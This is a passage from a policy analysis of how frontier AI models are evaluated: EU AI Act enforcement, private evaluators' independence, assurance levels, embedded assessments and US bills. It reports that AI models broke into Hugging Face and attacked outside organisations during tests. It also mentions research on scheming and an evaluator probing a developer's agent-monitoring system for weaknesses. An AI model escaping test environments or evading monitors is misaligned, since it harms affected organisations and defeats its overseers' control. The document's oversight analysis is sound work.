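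If Heron did badly in the evaluation, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes or even opens a case. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act.

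Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A provider can also be fined for refusing access to a model, so it cannot escape a penalty by withholding evidence of another breach. Before any fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

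In return, the Commission has to protect what it learns. Article 78 of the Act covers trade secrets and source code, and Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* includes duties to keep the information secure and to delete it once the Commission no longer needs it. Outside experts take on the same obligations. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can release information over a company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week. The American and British arrangements have no comparable procedure, and companies there share their secrets on terms set by agreement.

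It is less clear whether these powers apply before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased Heron. The interim measures suggest that the powers do apply before release, since keeping a model off the market makes most sense before it gets there. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the power to demand access is most secure for models already on the market, when any harm may have begun.

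### The Code of Practice and its exemptions

For testing before release, the EU relies mainly on developers to bring in outside evaluators. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must also give those evaluators adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, so the Code allows evaluators to test a model's capabilities as well as its refusals.

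A signatory can go without an external evaluator in two situations. The first is when the model is similarly safe to another that has already been through the process. This is sensible for small updates, since fully evaluating each one would take up scarce testers' time. But according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison rests partly on similar benchmark scores. A second Heron might match the first on mathematics and general knowledge yet be much better at locks, and a comparison that left out locks would miss this. How well the exemption works therefore depends on whether the company compares the models on the dangerous skills themselves.

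The other exemption applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Nobody had settled what "qualified" meant when the Code took effect. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on how independent and skilled these evaluators should be. In the same month, the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised criteria and acknowledged that most leading evaluators are outside the EU. A strict definition would leave fewer qualified evaluators and make the exemption easier to claim, while a loose one would let weak evaluators satisfy the rule. The Commission can ease that problem only by increasing the number of good evaluators. It plans to provide funding in 2027 for a European evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity.

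When an outside team evaluates a model, the developer must send any available report to the AI Office along with its own account of the model's risks. The AI Office can then learn what the team found without testing the model itself, although the developer chose the team.

### Has the Commission tested a model yet?

There is no public record of the Commission using Article 92 to test a model. It has spent 2026 acquiring the means to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the Commission's main testing tender is worth €9,080,000 and has six lots. Five cover particular risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber offence. The sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors would run workshops on how harm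 could happen, propose thresholds and write new tests that stay private to the Commission. The AI Office could also order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work that includes building the tests and assessing frontier models. Its partners include SaferAI, which models AI risks, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. SecureBio (2026) says it will fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts do on the same questions. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations. Sharing a supplier could make American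 and European results easier to compare, but both sets of tests could also miss any threat that SecureBio overlooks.

If every lot runs for three years, as FAR.AI's does, the tender is worth about €3 million a year. The UK institute's whole budget is more than 20 times that. The comparison overstates Britain's advantage, because the tender doesn't include the AI Office's own staff, but it gives some idea of how much testing the EU can buy.

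The Commission's first big enforcement case may come from accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so as of December 6 it had announced no formal case against either company.

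No human attacker directed the models in these incidents, so they are not misuse, but the legal dispute over them also matters for misuse testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubt the Act covers what happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission's reading prevails, it will have a much stronger claim to examine models before release; otherwise, its evaluators may have to wait until companies release them.

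### What consent and law have each delivered

Britain's institute has tested unreleased models since 2024, when it examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, and companies have published its findings in their system cards. The EU has a detailed procedure, a set of contractors and two companies' answers to its questions. Some of that difference is because the EU started later. The British team began work in November 2023, while the Commission's enforcement powers are four months old. The EU's rules may also have made some developers more careful without any public record of it.

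If a developer is willing and the launch is ten days away, the British institute can start at once with people who have tested the previous model. The Commission would first have to consult the AI Board, issue a decision specifying the access it wants and perhaps appoint experts, a process poorly suited to a launch schedule. But if the developer is unwilling, or stops cooperating after an embarrassing result, the British institute cannot compel it to provide access, whereas the Commission can, at least after the model is on the market.

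Britain could fix its weakness with a short law requiring developers of the most capable models to give the institute access before release. The EU's problem will take longer to solve, because it needs people who know how to test a frontier model when given its weights.

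## How do private evaluators work, and how independent are they?

A few private organisations have much of the expertise that the European Commission is trying to buy. Governments give them contracts, and developers bring them in before a launch and cite their results in system cards as outside evidence. The value of that evidence depends on what the developer asked the evaluators to do, and on what terms.

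### What developers ask them to do

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In its view, outside assessment can supplement a company's own testing but cannot replace it.

Sometimes the evaluator's job is to confirm a result. Suppose Heron's developer reports an uplift ratio of 2.8, just under the threshold of 3. An evaluator could repeat the trial with the same instructions and marking scheme. The Forum suggests saving this effort for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, as this one is. The evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, which the Forum admits is often difficult to get. Repeating a test can expose plain mistakes in how the developer ran it, or a score that changes a lot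 when someone rewords the question slightly.

An evaluator can also check the design of a test without rerunning it. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A reviewer would ask whether these exercises measure the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Similarly, biology questions about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review is most useful while the developer can still change the test, but it won't reveal whether someone later ran a well-designed test badly.

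A reviewer of the developer's reasoning checks the whole argument, from the test results to the decision to release. Heron's developer might argue that the model can't meaningfully help a beginner steal a bicycle, because the ratio is below 3 and the refusals hold for 40 hours. The reviewer would ask whether the volunteers resembled real thieves, whether 40 hours would deter a gang, and what else has to be true for the conclusion to follow.

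Finally, an evaluator can design and run its own tests. This is usually the most informative option for misuse, because an evaluator who repeats the developer's test misses whatever that test misses. The Forum suggests that a check on the developer's work may be enough for models far from a threshold, and that models near or above one might also need independent tests. That is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but the developer's own results determine how far the model appears to be from the threshold. A flawed internal test could therefore lead everyone to believe that independent tests are unnecessary.

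Developers also hire outside specialists to add expertise or staff. A biologist who writes questions for a developer's own test may greatly improve it, but is not checking the developer's claims. A system card that names an outside firm should therefore say whether the firm checked the developer's claims or only added expertise or staff.

### Who specialises in misuse?

The best-known specialist in cyberattacks is Irregular. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists it among the main outside evaluators. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. For biological and chemical weapons, the main specialists include the Commission's contractors FAR.AI and SecureBio. SecureBio has also evaluated versions of models without the usual refusals.

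Some of the most prominent evaluators mainly study risks other than misuse. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how substantial a task an AI system can carry out, which matters for misuse because an attacker could delegate work to the system. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing for safety and security.

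The Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that without common technical standards their results were hard to compare. A developer that needs a biological evaluation at short notice may have only one or two evaluators to choose from. The shortage gives good evaluators some bargaining power, but it makes it harder to insist on an evaluator with no ties to the industry.

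### Payment, choice, access and publication

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, as companies pay their financial auditors. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer can be compromised without falsifying anything, by choosing the gentler of two defensible wordings or deciding that a doubtful result needs no follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and AVERI, so this is partly the profession's criticism of its own position. An evaluator with other income is in a stronger position. SecureBio, for example, has public contracts on both sides of the Atlantic. Industry also funds research on evaluation. Google supported the RUSI report,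 though the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

Developers also choose their evaluators, and usually decide whether to have one at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company could keep any of these promises by inviting a lenient evaluator and leaving out one that had embarrassed it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

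Such rules would not remove personal ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. This is a fair objection to treating METR like a bank regulator. It is a weaker reason to expect METR to go easy on Anthropic, since METR has published several conclusions that the company is unlikely to have welcomed. But if personal ties had softened a finding, outsiders could not tell.

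Control over access and time affects the evidence more directly. An evaluator given five days and only a chat window may honestly report finding nothing. Even serious investigations can face such limits. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models came to break into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Gyges writes that any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

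The terms of publication can matter even more, because they determine whether anyone learns about the other problems. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method, but changed none of its conclusions. Both organisations deserve credit for this. But when a company vetoes a review, any disclosure of the veto right in it also goes unpublished, so the public sees only the reviews that companies allowed. An evaluator that knows about the veto may also write more cautiously from the start.

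METR obtained better terms for its next review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Other evaluators could easily adopt the same terms. Readers who know an important passage is missing can at least discount the conclusion or ask for the passage.

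Brundage and colleagues note that most such contracts are individually negotiated and that the public rarely sees their terms, which makes METR's disclosures unusually informative. When a system card reports that an outside evaluator found no serious problem, readers need to know about all four limits, but they seldom do.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels describe the audit, not the model, so an auditor could reach a damning conclusion at any level.

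AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mainly covers one system and depends heavily on information from the company. For Heron, the evaluator might test the version it received and rely on the developer's assurance that customers would get the same one. The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It might compare the version of Heron it tested with internal records and interview the staff who decide on releases. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

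At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer of the company's claims on trust. At AAL-4, continuous checking would let them rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. If Heron's developer swapped in a safer model whenever the evaluator logged on, an AAL-4 audit should catch it. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even a willing company cannot offer proof this strong.

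The scale would mainly help readers of audit reports. "Independently audited" can now mean a few days of questions through an online interface or months of work with company records, and a stated level would show which. It would not set a pass mark. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful requirements to audit against and strong incentives to meet them. There is not yet an agreed threshold for misuse. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For instance, an audit of Heron should expire if the developer gives it new tools.

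### Evaluators inside the company

One way to go beyond AAL-1 is to have evaluators work in the developer's office, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues call an embedded assessment. The evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, including access to internal systems, staff and documents. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already work on site.

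METR ran the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The investigation at OpenAI was the second.

Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site evaluators can investigate a surprising result immediately by asking the engineer who built the system. They can also test how safeguards work in practice, and the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. But evaluators may also come across secrets unrelated to their task and take up staff time, and the company may worry that they will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising and vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and using ready-made contracts.

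Its recommended terms address most of the limits on independence. The developer would explain any refusal of information. Assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions were material. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if nothing else worked. The terms do less about payment and the choice of evaluator, since the developer would still decide whom to invite.

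The paper concentrates on risks from a company's internal use of AI, and the case for embedding evaluators is more mixed when they are testing for misuse. A capability evaluation mostly needs the right version of the model and enough computing power and time, which an evaluator can often get without being embedded at the company. Embedding is more useful for testing safeguards, because many of them operate outside the model. If Heron's developer relies on staff to review suspicious accounts, an outsider with online access can learn whether a request was blocked but not whether anyone reads the alerts. An embedded evaluator could check this by sitting with the reviewer.

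Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described this access as employee-level. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), said that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto removes the worst of the old publication terms. But six people is a small team to evaluate one of the world's largest AI developers, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

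### Can developers trust evaluators with the access?

Companies often give security as their reason for limiting access, and it's a serious one. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies. They identified seven security risks from outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who studies its outputs or internals
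- tampering with the model
- escape of a method for bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after the work is over

The RUSI report pairs these with six types of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internals and training data, and rates the severity of each combination. It then assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Under this approach, a company should identify the risk that a particular request creates and apply proportionate controls, such as access that expires automatically, rather than refuse all access because some is dangerous. The report also says developers and evaluators should agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared security practices and revise them as threats change.

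METR's record shows why developers worry about evaluators' security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that holds unreleased models, or instructions for defeating their safeguards, is an attractive target. Small nonprofits will need outside money to defend themselves against the kind of attackers frontier developers worry about, and if developers provide that money, the evaluators will become more dependent on them.

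### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

An outside evaluator's judgement can depend heavily on material that the public never sees. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026, under terms that predated METR's employee-level access. The review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, rather than deliberate misuse by people.

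Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk.

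Without those examples, Anthropic's monitoring could reasonably have looked stronger to someone who read only the public version. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help someone evade the monitoring. But the public learned of the omission only because a reviewer had read both versions and was free to report the difference.

METR's next review, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and found a smaller gap of the same kind. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated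 an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same thing could easily happen with a misuse threshold. Heron's developer could truthfully announce that the model had not reached a ratio of 3 while its private report gave 2.9 with a wide margin of error. An outside reviewer allowed to publish only "we agree that it is below 3" would add very little.

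Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and listed the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines they had discussed. Because both versions of the review are public, readers can judge whether METR gave way or Anthropic improved its case.

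A trusted reviewer can do only so much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify cleanly. Misuse claims can be more precise, because trials with beginners give numerical results. But more of the evidence on misuse is too dangerous to publish, so the public has to rely more on the reviewer, which makes the reviewer's independence more important.

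### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on developers' employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

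The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three added that what the company said about the dismissals may have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell what happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

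The dispute could make both employees and companies less open with evaluators. If employees believe that an unwelcome conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will answer only what they are asked. Companies won't let evaluators into their offices if they think staff will ignore confidentiality rules. An agreement made in advance would help both. It could specify what employees may tell evaluators, who decides doubtful cases, and that nobody will be penalized for staying within those limits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues already include access to staff and legal protections among the terms that companies and evaluators should settle beforehand.

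### Outside auditors by December 31

The White House accord of September 29 could soon create more work for private auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The heads of five companies signed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The White House now lists SpaceX among the six companies in place of xAI.

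The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

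The scope of the audit is less certain. According to Mascellino, the September text includes misuse, but an auditor could assess a company's controls by checking its procedures and records, without testing how much a model helps an attacker. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's task more broadly as to "monitor model safety", but its description of the controls emphasises alignment and models that get into computer systems unexpectedly. A company could read these texts as a commitment to audit for accidents like the one at Hugging Face and do little about biological misuse.

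The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Each company writes its own minimum standards, but it must hire auditors a month before those standards are due. Hiring auditors early would be useful if they helped to draft demanding standards, though they would then be checking their own work. As Stan points out, the audit itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive the first findings much later. Those findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the public may never see them.

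*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses the deadline faces no formal penalty. On signing day, Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company that had hired an auditor would have some reason to complain about a rival that hadn't, but less reason to complain about a rival that had hired a lenient one, especially if its own auditor was no stricter.

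## Should the government test models itself or license others to do it?

The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own external auditor by December 31. Several proposals in Congress would remove or narrow that choice. One would put government testers inside the companies, while others would license private firms to do the checking. A single body could write a test, run it on a model, and decide what to do about the result, or these three jobs could be split among different bodies.

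### Who should write the tests?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to develop a test. A government institute can write it alone, which protects classified material and keeps the test independent of developers, but costs a lot and does nothing to build expertise elsewhere. It can work with hired experts, who know more about the subject but take time to coordinate. It can also give outside groups grants to write tests on their own, which draws more people into the field and leaves room for experiments, but officials know less about how each group built its test. Finally, the developer can write the test. The developer knows the model best and this option costs little, but it creates a conflict of interest.

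The memo recommends first identifying who is capable of writing a particular test. This depends on the expertise and model access the test requires, how secret the information is, and how much the work costs. Among the capable candidates, the memo favours whoever can produce a working test fastest and is independent enough given the severity of the potential harm. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice also depends on whether, and how soon, a public body could detect a faulty test.

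Thurnherr and colleagues consider three examples of misuse. They want government institutes to write the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because writing it may require classified information and very deep access to the model. For trials of whether a model helps people with unclassified knowledge, they recommend funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring developers to write some tests that others can verify. It makes sense to involve several groups because few people can design such trials and the routes to harm are many and uncertain. They recommend the same for cyberattacks when the testers can only question the model from outside, since much of the information is unclassified and experts work both inside and outside government.

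The US government has done the opposite for cyber, where agencies write a classified benchmark themselves under Executive Order 14409. They may have good reasons, such as knowledge of unpatched software flaws, but a benchmark that only its builders can see doesn't benefit from several groups trying different approaches.

The memo's distinction between the two biological cases is useful but a little too simple. The memo rightly warns against exaggerating the need for security clearances, since a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. But a test written entirely from public knowledge can still produce dangerous transcripts. Outside groups may not need clearances to write such a test, but they do need secure computers and a rule about who can see the model's answers.

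### Can one body write a test and another run it?

One organization can often write a test and another run it. Some tests work on any model, so the people who write them don't need access to the model being tested. A government institute could write a secret test and have a private laboratory run it, or buy a test from specialists and run it in its own secure rooms.

If one body writes a test and another runs it, the one running it may misread the result, because interpreting it takes knowledge of how the test was built. Suppose a private firm runs the Lock Institute's trial of Heron, the invented model that knows about bicycle locks, and all the beginners fail. Heron may be useless, or the practice lock may be stiffer than a real one. The people who built the trial would probably think of checking the lock, but the firm might not. Testers also have to find the prompts and tools that bring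 out a particular model's abilities, which they can do only by working with the model, so they have to write some of the test while running it.

Thurnherr and colleagues cite nine case studies of auditing in other industries. In these cases, public bodies, or private bodies appointed by them, tended to have a larger role where the risk was high and the information sensitive. According to the same research, too much public involvement can make the system less efficient.

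### What the bills would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ on who should do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have the government do the testing. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who said companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

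Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both this bill and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act rely on what they call independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that audit AI developers. However, the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

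The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote and introduced in July, shows in detail how licensing could work. The revised version may differ on some of what follows. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its heaviest duties to developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation for continuous assessment and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad findings.

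According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a time-limited order suspending or restricting the model.

This design has a surprising gap in misuse testing before release. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that the bill never requires anyone, public or private, to judge before launch whether a model should be blocked. The assessor's minimum reporting schedule follows the calendar, so a developer could receive a report in January, launch a much more capable Heron in March and get the next report in July. The bill lets the assessor report more often, and a conscientious one would examine the model sooner, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for the findings before launching.

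The bill's definitions also cause problems. It treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private auditor would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, which is a political judgement more than a technical one. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form". This sensibly exempts a model that repeats a textbook, but it is much less clear whether it exempts one that finds the right page, points out a beginner's mistake and explains how to correct it. Much of the uplift in a volunteer trial could come from that kind of help.

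Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a different arrangement in June in a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have established CAISI in law and had it license auditors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a licensed auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do net harm as written because it overrode so many state laws.

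Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on June 10 for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The important requirement is that the tester be "qualified", because a "third party" could be CAISI or a private firm, which fits almost every proposal here.

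### The research-centre proposal

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the cyber standard and applies it. The federation would have the assessments done by federally funded research centres, which are independent organisations that do long-term work for government departments. Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud computing services, which also separates the assessor from the agency that gives approval.

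The centres' sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI developers for income. The Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take more time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts and suitable staff.

This would be a real improvement for the cyber benchmark, but it is less independent than it looks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and itself sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that takes no money from OpenAI might still hesitate to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark is bad. The government could reduce this problem by giving the check to a laboratory that answers to another department. Lawrence Livermore, which the Energy Department sponsors, would also bring some knowledge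 of biology, whereas the Federation chose its centres for their work on AI and cybersecurity.

### Six criteria

The table compares these arrangements with the present one, in which developers choose their own evaluators. The ratings assume that, under the first three arrangements, the law gives evaluators access to models.

| Criterion | Government agency | Licensed private evaluators | Research centres assess, agencies decide | Developer picks its evaluator |
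|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to classified knowledge | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Technical staff | Skilled but few | Best access to specialists, but still few | Good for cyber, less certain for biology | Same specialists as the licensed firms |
| Independence from developers | Strong | Mixed, and weak if developers choose and pay | Strong | Weak |
| Independence from politicians | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Fairly strong |
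| Speed | Good if well funded | Slow to set up, then good | Slower, with an extra step | Good |
| Public legitimacy | Strong if it can publish | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |

The clearest advantage of government testing is access to classified knowledge. Some private staff can get clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale work with classified material difficult for private firms, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some fields. This advantage matters a great deal for tests about advanced weapons, but very little for many other tests.

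Licensing would do less to ease the shortage of testers than its supporters suggest, because CAISI, the private firms and the developers all recruit from the same small group of people, and licensing doesn't train more of them. Private firms can pay more and hire faster than the government. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that at that scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

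Having only five customers also weakens the case for competition. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But a firm that loses one of five customers may lose a fifth of its income or far more. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that reputation will keep the firms honest, since no developer wants an assessor known for being slow or incompetent. Developers would certainly drop a slow assessor, but they have less reason to drop a lenient one, so the pressure for rigour has to come mainly from the government's power to take away a licence, as the newsletter also expects.

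Government testers have the opposite weakness. The clearest example is the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that the controls followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic replied that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Sexton notes that the controls were not based on a systematic evaluation, and that the government later lifted them without explaining why. The government may have been right about the danger, but nobody outside it could check, and the same officials would have authority over a public testing agency.

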